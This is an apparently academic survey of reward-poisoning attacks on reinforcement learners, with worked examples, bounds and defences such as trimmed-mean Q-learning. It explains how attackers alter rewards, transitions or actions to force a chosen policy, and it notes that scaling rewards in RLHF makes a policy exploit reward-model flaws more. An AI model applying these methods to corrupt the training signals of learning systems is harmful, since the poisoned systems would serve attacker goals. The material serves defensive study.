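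Reward scale also matters in RLHF, the usual way of training language models. The RLHF objective penalises the policy for drifting from its reference model, with weight β, so the size of a reward difference affects how strongly the policy favours the higher-scoring answer. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. After training to the optimum, the model chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. An attacker who triples every reward raises that to 95%, even though the EPIC and STARC distances between the original and tripled rewards are both 0. If the reward model has a flaw, tripling the rewards makes the policy exploit it more.

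## What it costs to force a chosen policy

Forcing a particular behaviour, such as making a delivery robot always take a certain street, is harder than causing damage of any kind, because the false rewards must make the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ better than every alternative. The effort required depends on how the learner gets its data. An attacker who poisons a stored dataset alters it once, while one who tampers with a live reward signal may have to alter it at every step.

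### Poisoning a stored dataset

The learner that Ma and colleagues attack estimates an MDP from a batch of recorded steps and solves it. The attacker replaces the recorded rewards $\mathbf{r}^0$ with false rewards $\mathbf{r}$, looking for the smallest change that makes $\pi^\dagger$ the solution of the learner's own optimisation problem. Such nested problems are usually hard, but here one substitution removes the inner problem. If $\pi^\dagger$ is the best policy, then the best action in any next state $s'$ is $\pi^\dagger(s')$, so the attacker can write $Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s'))$ in place of the maximum in the Bellman equation:

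$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\mathbf{r},\,\hat R,\,Q}\quad & \|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}^0\|_\alpha \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \hat R(s,a) = \text{average recorded reward for } (s,a) \\
& Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \times \text{average of } Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s')) \text{ over the next states } s' \\
& Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)
\end{aligned}$$

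The number $\alpha$ selects the norm. The constraints are linear, and the norm is convex for any $\alpha \ge 1$, so a standard solver can find the smallest perturbation that forces the target policy. The margin $\varepsilon$ is needed because, if the target action only had to be strictly better, the attacker could always shrink the perturbation slightly by moving closer to a tie, and no smallest perturbation would exist.

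An attacker can force any target policy by changing the rewards. Ma and colleagues prove this by giving every target action a Q-value of $\varepsilon$ and every other action a Q-value of 0. Each Q-table has exactly one matching reward function, which here assigns $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ to target actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ to the rest. In the two-state example, the reward is 1 for staying and 0 for moving, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the attacker wants the agent to move in both states. With a margin of $\varepsilon = 1$, the proof's rewards are 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying. These rewards force the target policy, but the change has an L2 size of 2.69. The solver finds a smaller change, of size 2, which sets the reward to 0 for staying and 1 for moving.

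The attacker can also estimate the price before solving anything. Let $Q^0$ be the optimal Q-values for the clean data, and define the shortfall of the target policy as

$$\kappa(\varepsilon) = \max_s \Big[\max_{a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)} Q^0(s,a) - Q^0(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) + \varepsilon\Big]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ or 0, whichever is larger. This is the furthest that the target action falls behind in any state, plus the margin. If the batch has $T$ records, of which $n$ belong to the rarest state-action pair, the cheapest attack has a size between

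$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\kappa(\varepsilon)\, n^{1/\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\kappa(\varepsilon)\, T^{1/\alpha}$$

For the lower bound, the attack must close a difference of $\kappa$ between two Q-values, so at least one of them must move by $\kappa/2$. Changing rewards by at most $x$ moves no Q-value by more than $x/(1-\gamma)$, so some estimated reward must change by at least $(1-\gamma)\kappa/2$. The learner averages all records for the same state and action, and the smallest change that moves an average by a given amount shifts every record equally, which gives the factor $n^{1/\alpha}$. The upper bound follows from an explicit attack that raises the Q-values of the target actions by $\kappa/2$, lowers the others by $\kappa/2$, and solves for the rewards. Each reward then changes by at most $\kappa/2$ from the change in its Q-value plus $\gamma\kappa/2$ from the change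 in the value of the next state.

In the two-state example with a margin of 1, the shortfall is 2. The bounds on the L2 size are 0.1 and 3.8, and its true value is 2. If the batch held 100 copies of each of its four records, the same attack would still have an L∞ size of 1, but its L2 size would be 20 and its L1 size 400.

Ma and colleagues also ran the attack on three larger tasks. In the first grid world, entering a cell reduces the agent's reward by 1 or 10, depending on the cell's colour, and the attacker makes the agent take another route to the goal. In the second, the attacker sends the agent to a more distant goal. The third task uses 400 recorded steps from a simulated vehicle that should drive to the origin, and the attack makes it drive to a point one unit away instead.

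| Task | Size of attack (L2) | Size of clean rewards (L2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, different route | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% |
| Grid world, distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3.4% |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.65% |

For the vehicle, the typical change is about 0.04 per reward, on rewards with a typical size of 5.6. In the first grid world, a single change of 2.139 at the goal cell makes up about two thirds of the attack's squared size.

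The ratios are a poor guide to vulnerability, however. In the two-state example, the attack has size 2 and the clean rewards have size 1.41, a ratio of 141%. Adding 100 to every clean reward changes no decision and leaves the required attack size at 2, but it raises the size of the clean rewards to 201, so the ratio drops to 1%. A low ratio can therefore mean that the target policy was nearly as good as the best one, or only that the rewards are far from zero. The shortfall avoids this ambiguity because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it.

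The vehicle example also shows that the guarantee of a successful attack depends on the learner. The controller fits a quadratic function of position, velocity and force to the reward data. The best policy for a quadratic reward is always linear in the state, so no change to the rewards can make this learner adopt a non-linear policy, or even certain linear ones. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a target that is the best policy for some quadratic reward.

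### Tampering while the agent learns

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers a Q-learning agent that learns as it acts. After each step, the attacker looks at the agent's whole Q-table and adds a number $\delta_t$ to the reward, with $|\delta_t| \le \Delta$. The attack is adaptive if $\delta_t$ depends on the Q-table, and non-adaptive if it depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Under an adaptive attack, the same action in the same state can earn different false rewards at different times, so the Q-values may never settle.

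They do end up inside a band, with probability 1:

$$\big|Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{for every state and action}$$

The band is as wide as the general bound for fixed reward changes. To prove that the Q-values end up in this band, Zhang and colleagues compare the attacked learner with two hypothetical learners that start from the same Q-table and go through the same states and actions. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other always receives the true reward minus Δ. The result of a Q-learning update increases with the reward and the next state's value, so the attacked learner's Q-values stay between those of the other two at every step. The hypothetical learners have fixed reward functions, so their Q-values converge to the two edges of the band. The proof requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state and that its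 step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

Three thresholds for Δ follow.

| Threshold | Formula | Consequence | Two-state example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | $\frac{1-\gamma}{2}$ × smallest action gap | below it, the agent ends up with the truly best policy | 0.05 |
| $\Delta_2$ | $\frac{1-\gamma}{2}$ × largest shortfall of the target action in any state | below it, no attack can keep the target policy in place | 0.05 |
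| $\Delta_3$ | $\frac{1+\gamma}{2}$ × the same shortfall | above it, a non-adaptive attack succeeds | 0.95 |

For the two-state example with "move in both states" as the target, these theorems leave open everything from 0.05 to 0.95. A short calculation fills the gap. Suppose the false rewards are fixed and the agent moves at every step. It collects at most Δ each time, so the value $V$ of moving forever is at most $10\Delta$. If it stays once before it goes back to moving, it gets at least $1-\Delta$ now and $0.9V$ afterwards. Moving is the better choice only if

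$$V > 1 - \Delta + 0.9V, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 0.1V > 1 - \Delta$$

Since $0.1V$ is at most Δ, this requires $\Delta > 0.5$. Any budget above 0.5 is enough, because the attacker can lower the reward for staying to just under 0.5 and raise the reward for moving to just over 0.5.

An adaptive attacker cannot do better in this example. As long as moving has the higher Q-value, that value settles at $10\Delta$ or less. If $\Delta$ is below 0.5, each exploratory "stay" then raises the estimate for staying by at least about the step size times $1-2\Delta$. Because the agent never stops exploring, the estimate for staying eventually exceeds the estimate for moving.

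The certificate of 0.05 is too low because it is calculated for one state at a time. A budget just above 0.05 is enough to make the agent leave A for a slightly more attractive B. But the target policy also requires the agent to leave B, which would require A to be more attractive. No set of rewards can make each state more attractive than the other, so the attacker must use the immediate rewards to overcome the whole difference of 1 between staying and moving.

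The construction behind $\Delta_3$ is inefficient for a different reason. It raises the Q-value for moving from 9 to just over 9.5, lowers the Q-value for staying from 10 to just under 9.5, and solves for the rewards, which come out near 0.95 for both actions. This raises the reward for moving by about 0.95 but lowers the reward for staying by only about 0.05. Subtracting 0.45 from both rewards gives the attack with Δ just above 0.5, so 0.45 of the construction's perturbation is a constant shift that has no effect on decisions.

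The gap between the two thresholds widens as the discount factor increases. With $\gamma = 0.99$ they are 0.005 and 0.995 in this example, while the true requirement is 0.5 for every discount factor. Zhang and colleagues also found a loose bound in their own test case, a five-state corridor where the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at one end. There $\Delta_2$ is 0.0069 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.132, yet attacks with $\Delta = 0.1$ worked.

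### How long the attack takes

A budget above $\Delta_3$ guarantees that the attack eventually succeeds, but this can take a very long time. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait until the agent has tried every action in every state, and an agent that mostly takes its preferred action may rarely reach some states. For example, an agent that has two actions, explores 10% of the time, and prefers to walk right along a corridor goes left with probability 0.05 per step. The probability of ten steps left in a row is about $10^{-13}$. The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for non-adaptive attacks therefore grows exponentially with the number of states.

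An adaptive attacker can lead the agent to the states that matter. The "fast adaptive attack" of Zhang and colleagues ranks the target states by their distance from the start and begins with the most distant. It rewards whatever actions bring the agent there, teaches it the target action, and moves on to the next target state without disturbing the actions it has already taught. If there are $k$ target states, the bound on the number of steps contains the factor $(|A|/\epsilon)^k$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\epsilon$ the exploration rate. With two actions and 10% exploration this is $20^k$, or 8,000 for three target states. The total is polynomial in the number of states only under several conditions:

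- the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states;
- the environment resembles a grid world, where a random walk reaches any state in polynomial time;
- episodes are not much longer than the number of states;
- Δ is large enough that the attack never has to cut a false reward short.

In the five-state corridor, the last condition requires Δ = 1, more than seven times $\Delta_3$. Over 100,000 steps, the non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2 left the agent off target for an average of 9,430 steps, while the fast adaptive attack with Δ = 1 left it off target for 30. Zhang and colleagues then trained a second reinforcement learning system to improve on the fast attack, and this reduced the average to 13. At Δ = 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

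The evidence that non-adaptive attacks need exponential time is weaker than the evidence that adaptive attacks can be fast. The theorem for non-adaptive attacks gives only an upper bound on the time they take, so it doesn't rule out faster ones. The evidence that they are slow comes from the corridor, where exploration takes exponential time, and from simulations with 3 to 12 states, where the time taken by the best non-adaptive attack found grew roughly exponentially.

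### Paying at every step

Zhang and colleagues cap each change but do not penalize the attacker for the total. In the two-state example, the attack with Δ just above 0.5 adds a false bonus to every move, and a successfully attacked agent moves forever. The attacker therefore adds more than 0.5 at every step, and the total grows in proportion to time.

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by leaving the rewards for target actions unchanged and lowering only the others. The attacker then changes a reward only when the agent deviates from the target policy, which a competent learner does less and less often. In the two-state example, the reward for moving remains 0, so the attacker must lower the reward for staying below 0. This cut of more than 1 is over twice the largest single change that the other attack needs, but the attacker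 makes it only when the agent stays.

Their agents maximise the average reward per step, without discounting, which suits tasks that never end, such as managing an inventory. To make $\pi^\dagger$ the best policy, it is enough to make it better than its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 20 states and four actions there are 60 neighbours, against about a trillion policies in total. For a neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $\rho'$ be its average reward and $\mu'(s)$ the share of time it spends in $s$, and let $\rho^\dagger$ be the average reward of the target policy. The cheapest attack that leaves target actions alone lowers the reward for $a$ in $s$ by

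$$\chi(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho' - \rho^\dagger + \epsilon}{\mu'(s)}\right]_+$$

If the neighbour earns 0.1 more per step and spends a fifth of its time in $s$, the attacker has to cut its reward there by 0.5 plus five times the margin $\epsilon$. Rarely visited states need larger cuts because the neighbour receives the lowered reward less often.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attack always exists if the attacker may also change the rewards for target actions, and that its cost is between $\frac{\alpha}{2}\max\chi$ and the norm of all the cuts $\chi$. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs, and it replaces the $1-\gamma$ of the discounted case. When actions lead deterministically to different states, $\alpha$ is 0 and the lower bound is trivial. The theorem also assumes that every policy eventually visits every state,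 which rules out the two-state example, where an agent that always stays never visits the other state.

In simulations with four states, Rakhsha and colleagues attacked an agent that used UCRL, a standard algorithm that prefers actions whose value is still uncertain. The agent learned the target policy both when the attacker could change any reward and when the attacker left the rewards for target actions alone. The total size of the changes grew linearly with time in the first case, while the average change per step fell towards zero in the second. If the agent is instead a planner that receives the poisoned rewards once, before it starts, the attacker can sometimes make much smaller changes when it is free to change every reward.

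The attacker can also poison the transition probabilities, for example by interfering with supply and demand so that a shop's stock changes in unexpected ways. This is harder than poisoning rewards, and sometimes impossible. If all rewards are equal, every policy has the same return whatever the transitions are. In the two-state example, staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0 in both states, so no change to the transitions can make moving worthwhile. An attack succeeds if the target policy's expected future reward is high enough compared with that from the worst state. The attacker then makes deviating from the policy worse by redirecting the other actions towards the state with the lowest value under that policy. In the four-state simulations, attacks on rewards worked for every margin tried, while attacks on transitions became infeasible for margins above 0.85.

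### When false rewards must look valid

A system that expects rewards between 0 and 1 may reject anything outside that range. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this restriction can defeat an attacker who changes rewards only for non-target actions. The two-state example is a borderline case, because the attacker can lower the reward for staying only to 0, which leaves staying and moving tied.

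The paper's example has two states and episodes of two steps. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 per step in the first state and 0.6 in the second, moving gives 1 in both, and the attacker wants the agent to stay in both. An agent that starts in the first state and stays there earns 0.5. Even if the attacker cuts the reward for moving from 1 to 0, an agent that moves and then stays in the second state earns 0.6, so the attack fails however large the total budget.

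The failure depends on the rule that target actions keep their true rewards in every state. If every episode began in the first state, the attacker could falsify the 0.6 reward at little cost, because an agent following the target policy would never reach the second state. But when episodes can begin in either state, the attacker incurs a cost for that change in every episode that starts in the second.

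An attacker who also controls the agent's actions can get around the limit. In the attack of Rangi and colleagues, whenever the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker secretly substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The agent's choice then does not affect the next state, and the non-target action appears to give a lower immediate reward, provided that target actions give more than 0. Changing only actions or only rewards fails in some environments. The combined attack works against any learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, the rate of the best known algorithms. The total corruption it needs also grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. No attack can succeed against all such learners with a lower rate of corruption, because one of them, an algorithm built to resist corruption, keeps its regret below about $\sqrt T + C^2$ under a total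 corruption of $C$. If $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, that learner still ends up with the best policy for the true environment.

If the rewards are unbounded, the attacker does not need to alter actions or even know the environment. In Rangi and colleagues' attack, the attacker estimates the average rewards from what the agent receives and punishes each deviation from the chosen policy by more than the agent could gain later in the episode. In the two-state example, with ten steps left, the false reward for staying would be a little under −10, whereas an attacker who knew the environment could use a number just below 0. The larger penalty makes up for not knowing where the actions lead. Since deviations become rare, the total change to the rewards still grows only like $\sqrt T$, with an extra logarithmic factor.

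### Environments that resist cheap attacks

Most of these attacks assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so the attacker can lower one reward without changing any other. Learners with many states have to generalise, so what they learn about one action affects their estimates for others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The reward at step $h$ of an episode is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$ for some weight vector $\theta_h$. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair.

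They call an environment attackable for a target policy if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in nearly all of $T$ episodes at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per episode goes to zero. Whether this is possible depends on the solution $\epsilon^*$ of a convex quadratic programme, in which the attacker looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger_h$:

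$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s) \\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h \\
& \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt d
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints require the target action to beat every other action by a margin $\epsilon$ and to keep its true reward. They apply at every step $h$, in every state the target policy visits at that step. The third constraint, in which $d$ is the number of features, limits the size of the false rewards. The environment is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*$ is positive. Otherwise, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call it intrinsically robust, and a successful attack has a cost proportional to $T$.

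In the two-state example, with one feature per state-action pair and either state as a possible start, $d$ is 4 and the weights equal the rewards. The reward for moving must stay at 0. The norm constraint lets the attacker lower the reward for staying to $-\sqrt2$ in both states, so $\epsilon^*$ is about 1.41 and the environment is attackable.

In some environments, an attacker cannot force its chosen policy without changing the rewards of the target actions. For example, a learner might model a heater's reward as a straight-line function of its power. It can choose 1 or 2 kilowatts in the bedroom and 3 or 4 in the kitchen, and the true rewards for 1 to 4 kilowatts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The attacker wants the learner to choose the lower setting in both rooms, which requires a downward-sloping line. But the rewards for the target actions, 1 and 3 kilowatts, must stay at 0.2 and 0.6, and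 those two points fix an upward-sloping line. The higher setting therefore beats the lower one by 0.2 in each room, so $\epsilon^*$ is −0.2. The attacker could still make the line slope downwards by falsifying the target rewards too, but it would have to do so in every episode.

The proof that a positive $\epsilon^*$ allows an attack with a small total change to the rewards follows the reasoning of Rakhsha and colleagues. The attacker reports the false reward only when the learner deviates from the chosen policy. Each deviation adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to the learner's regret under the false rewards, so the number of deviations is at most that regret divided by $\epsilon^*$. In the two-state example, suppose the attacker cuts the reward for staying by 1.1, to −0.1. If the learner's regret after a million steps is 1,000, it has stayed at most 10,000 times, and the attacker has changed the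 rewards by at most 11,000 in total. Changing both rewards by 0.55 gives the same margin, but the total change would have been 550,000. If the regret grows like $\sqrt T$, then after 100 million steps the limit on the first attack's total change is 110,000, ten times higher, while the second attack's total is 55 million.

For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider the learner LSVI-UCB, which fits linear Q-values by regression and adds a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain. Suppose an attack made it follow the target policy almost always, with total falsification small compared with $T$. Nearly all its data would then come from target actions, with almost entirely true rewards. Its estimates for those actions would approach the truth, and it would still have to rank them above the alternatives. Its fitted weights would therefore satisfy the constraints with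 a margin of at least 0, which contradicts a negative $\epsilon^*$. In the heater example, the learner would repeatedly observe the true rewards at 1 and 3 kilowatts, recover the true line, and turn the heaters up.

This argument gives a weaker guarantee than "intrinsically robust" may suggest. It shows that at least one standard learner resists small attacks, but another no-regret learner in the same environment might not. A shorter argument handles the borderline case $\epsilon^* = 0$, but it covers only false rewards that the programme allows, and the programme can exclude small changes that a sup-norm budget would permit. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues connect the programme to the threshold $\Delta_3$ with the formula $\epsilon^* = \frac{2}{1+\gamma}(\Delta - \Delta_3)$, which in the two-state example is positive for any Δ above 0.95. That matches the construction of Zhang and colleagues,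 which raises the reward for moving. An attacker who cannot change that reward needs a Δ above 1.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the programme on three simulated control tasks with nonlinear dynamics. The attacker wanted a two-legged running robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. For each task, the researchers trained a network to produce features that make the environment approximately linear, then solved the programme with those features. Because training is random, repeated runs on the same task gave different features, and the researchers used the programme to classify some as vulnerable and others as robust. They collected 100 of each and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

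| Task | Classified vulnerable: learner adopted the target behaviour | Classified robust: learner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The classification predicts the outcome well, though the attack still succeeded in 7% to 12% of the cases classified as robust. What the result means for the tasks themselves is less clear, because the robot's physics were the same in every run and only the learned features differed. A robust result therefore describes one learned representation of the robot, not the robot itself. The paper warns that guarantees may not carry over to the underlying environment, although its conclusion refers to predicting attack success in the original environments. A developer who finds a negative $\epsilon^*$ has grounds for some confidence in a learner that uses those features, but would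 have to solve the programme again after retraining them.

The attacker in the theorem also knows the environment exactly. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack for an attacker who has to estimate it. The attacker first rewards the learner for trying the target policy, then uses the data from those episodes to work out how heavily to penalise everything else. Under several further assumptions about the learner and the data, the attack's total cost grows like $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a cost that grows like $\sqrt T$.

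## When only a fraction of the rewards is corrupted

Unlike a sup-norm budget, a fraction budget leaves most rewards intact, but the attacker can often replace the rest with numbers of any size. A service that learns from user ratings faces this kind of corruption when a few of its users are malicious. Flipped preference labels are another example.

The usual model of a fraction budget comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data is bad. Under this model, called Huber contamination, the learner observes the true reward with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise observes a number drawn from a distribution that the adversary chooses.

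### What rare false rewards do to ordinary Q-learning

If the true rewards for an action average $R(s,a)$ and the false ones average $c(s,a)$, the learner sees an average of

$$\tilde R(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)R(s,a) + \varepsilon\, c(s,a) = R(s,a) + \varepsilon\,[\,c(s,a) - R(s,a)\,]$$

Maity and Mitra (2024) prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that ordinary Q-learning with suitably shrinking step sizes converges to the optimal Q-values for $\tilde R$. The learner in effect solves a different MDP, as in Huang and Zhu's proof for fixed false signals. Because $c$ is unbounded, the attacker can push the Q-values arbitrarily far from $Q^*$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

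In their example, the agent starts in a state where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1, and it never returns to that state. Suppose the attacker controls 1% of the rewards and reports −199 for the good action and +199 for the bad one. The good action then averages $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 199 = -1$, and the bad one averages +1. The learner prefers the wrong action, and both Q-values are off by 2. If the false rewards have magnitude 10,199 instead of 199, both Q-values are off by 102.

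If the attacker can change each corrupted reward by at most $B$, the average reward moves by at most $\varepsilon B$. In the long run, a capped Huber attack is therefore equivalent to a sup-norm attack with $\Delta = \varepsilon B$, and the earlier bound on values becomes

$$\|\tilde Q^* - Q^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\varepsilon B}{1-\gamma}$$

while the regret is at most $2\varepsilon B/(1-\gamma)$. In the two-state example, the policy is safe while $\varepsilon B$ is below 0.05, and making the agent move in both states takes an $\varepsilon B$ just above 0.5. An attacker who controls 1% of the rewards would need changes of more than 50, which any check on the range of rewards would catch. If false rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, no change can exceed 1, so the attacker would have to corrupt more than half of the rewards.

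These results concern long-run averages, and a practical learner can fail at lower corruption rates. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, tested agents in 50 random grid mazes that paid a reward only at the goals. The attacker flipped the sign of that reward with probability $p$. This makes the average reward $(1-2p)$ times the true one, so the best policy stays the same for any $p$ below 0.5. Yet agents that had already learned a route did worse at $p = 0.3$, and above 0.4 all the learned policies were wrong.

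The likely reason is the agents' fixed step size of 0.125, which keeps recent rewards influential however long training lasts. Six false rewards in a row are enough to turn an estimate of +1 negative. The agent then avoids the goal and stops collecting the true rewards that would correct the estimate. Majadas and colleagues also found consecutive attacks the most damaging. Flipping the reward at every visit to a goal required the fewest false rewards in total to break the policies.

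### Replacing the average

Ordinary Q-learning is vulnerable because one extreme number can move an average by any amount. Maity and Mitra replace each incoming reward with a trimmed mean of all the rewards observed so far for the same state and action. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the recorded rewards into two halves.
2. From the first half, it computes a low and a high cut-off, each a little more than a fraction $8\varepsilon$ from its end of the sorted list.
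3. It moves any reward in the second half that lies outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off, then averages that half.
4. It caps the result at a threshold based on $\bar r$, the largest size a true reward can have.
5. It uses the result in the usual Q-learning update.

With $\varepsilon$ = 1% and plenty of data, the cut-offs are near the 8th and 92nd percentiles, so a false reward of −199 counts as no worse than an ordinary bad reward. The cut-offs meet at the median when $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/16, and the guarantee holds only for smaller $\varepsilon$. The threshold in step 4 keeps the trimmed mean from sending the Q-values far off early in training, when there is too little data for it to be reliable.

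After $T$ iterations, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the error is at most

$$\|Q_T - Q^*\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\|Q_0 - Q^*\|_\infty}{T} + O\!\left(\frac{\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt T}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\bar r\sqrt\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term comes from the initial guess and the second from sampling noise. Both vanish with more training, at the rate known for Q-learning without an attack, but the third term remains. With $\bar r = 1$, $\varepsilon$ = 1% and γ = 0.99, the third term is 10 times an unspecified constant, while values range from −100 to 100.

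Maity and Mitra conjecture that an error proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is unavoidable. A small example shows where this error comes from. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, so its rewards have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Another action always gives 0, but an adversary changes 1% of its observed rewards to 10. The observed rewards for the two actions have the same distribution, so any method's estimate of at least one of the true means will be off by at least 0.05. At γ = 0.99, that is an error of at least 5 in the value of repeating the action forever.

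The example depends on a genuine reward far above the typical one. When the true rewards have a known hard limit $\bar r$, the cruder method of clipping every observed reward to the range from $-\bar r$ to $\bar r$ has a better long-run bound than the trimmed mean. No false reward can then differ from the true one by more than $2\bar r$, so under Huber contamination ordinary Q-learning ends up within $2\varepsilon\bar r/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$, a bound of 2 for the numbers above. The trimmed mean is therefore most useful for rewards with no hard limit, such as trading profits. The theorem extends to these rewards if the learner knows bounds on their means and variances.

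The adversary in this theorem is stronger than Huber's, because it sees everything and picks which iterations to corrupt. But the theorem also makes several assumptions in the learner's favour:

- In every iteration, the learner receives a fresh reward and next state for every state-action pair, as it might from a simulator.
- The learner knows $\varepsilon$ and the bound on the rewards.
- The next states are genuine.
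- The corrupted share stays below $\varepsilon$ at every point in training, so at 1% the first 99 iterations are clean.

Work from 2025 and 2026 removes some of these assumptions. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), the learner updates its estimates as data arrives from a single stream of experience, and a slowly growing function of time replaces the known reward bounds. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) also lets the adversary falsify the states the learner observes. Its algorithm groups the stream into batches and computes a robust estimate of the Bellman update from each. The error bound is that of ordinary Q-learning plus a small term that grows with the corrupted fraction. When only the rewards are corrupt, no algorithm can have a better worst-case dependence on that fraction.

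Both results use Huber's model, in which false rewards occur at random steps, so every action has about the same share of them. An attacker who picks the steps can instead concentrate the false rewards on one action. If the agent tries an action in 1% of its steps, corrupting 1% of all rewards is enough to falsify every reward for that action.

### Attacks on deep agents as they train

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of concentration against agents with neural networks. They capped the number of corrupted steps, the change at any one step, and the total change within an episode. Their attacker sees each state, action and reward as it occurs and knows which states and actions are possible. It does not know the learning algorithm or how the environment works, and it has too little memory or computing power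 to learn from past steps.

The attacks penalise the agent for certain actions in each state. One discourages actions close to those of an arbitrary policy, because some of them may be essential. The other discourages all actions except those of a random policy. In both, as in the attack of Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker saves effort by not changing the rewards for actions that the agent will eventually prefer.

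The experiments covered six learning algorithms and eight standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making simulated robots run. The cap on a single change was three to seven times the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the cap was 25 and the difference was 4. Xu and colleagues meant the cap per episode to stay below the difference in total return between the best and worst policies, but the listed cap is higher in two tasks. It is 200 against a difference of 100 for a car climbing a hill, and 500 against 400 for a two-link pendulum.

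The table gives the return of the best policy that the Hopper agents found during 600,000 training steps, averaged over ten runs. SAC and TD3, two common learning algorithms, both reach about 3,500 without an attack. The targeted attack discourages actions close to an arbitrary policy. The random attack shifts the reward by a fixed amount at random times.

| Share of steps corrupted | SAC, targeted | TD3, targeted | SAC, random | TD3, random |
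|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,463 | 3,443 | 3,468 | 3,580 |
| 0.5% | 3,335 | 2,845 | 3,414 | 3,524 |
| 1% | 2,220 | 159 | 3,355 | 3,482 |
| 2% | 55 | 23 | 3,492 | 3,021 |

The targeted attack has little effect on SAC when it corrupts 0.5% of the rewards, but stops both agents from learning at 2%. Corrupting rewards at random times has little effect at any of these shares, because it shifts the average reward of every action equally. Xu and colleagues prove that such a shift is useless to the attacker if all episodes have the same length. Reversing the sign of the reward is also weak. With a budget of 1% of the steps and no cap on the size of a change, it leaves TD3 with a return of 3,157. The share of corrupted rewards therefore predicts the damage poorly unless one also knows which rewards the attacker chose.

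The attacks sometimes failed, for example against one algorithm on a spacecraft-landing task. They also cannot make the agent adopt a policy of the attacker's choice.

### Poisoning a fixed dataset

An agent that learns by acting may never find good behaviour if early penalties discourage the actions that lead to it. An agent that learns offline, from a stored dataset, sees the same actions whatever the rewards are. Offline algorithms are also usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid behaviour the dataset does not cover. For example, if the data comes from a competent driver, the agent will drive somewhat competently even with bad rewards.

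*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) introduces the policy contrast attack for this setting. The attacker trains its own agents on the dataset to find some good policies and a bad one, then alters the rewards so that the bad policy looks good and the good ones look bad. The attacker needs the whole dataset, but doesn't need to know the victim's algorithm or observe its training.

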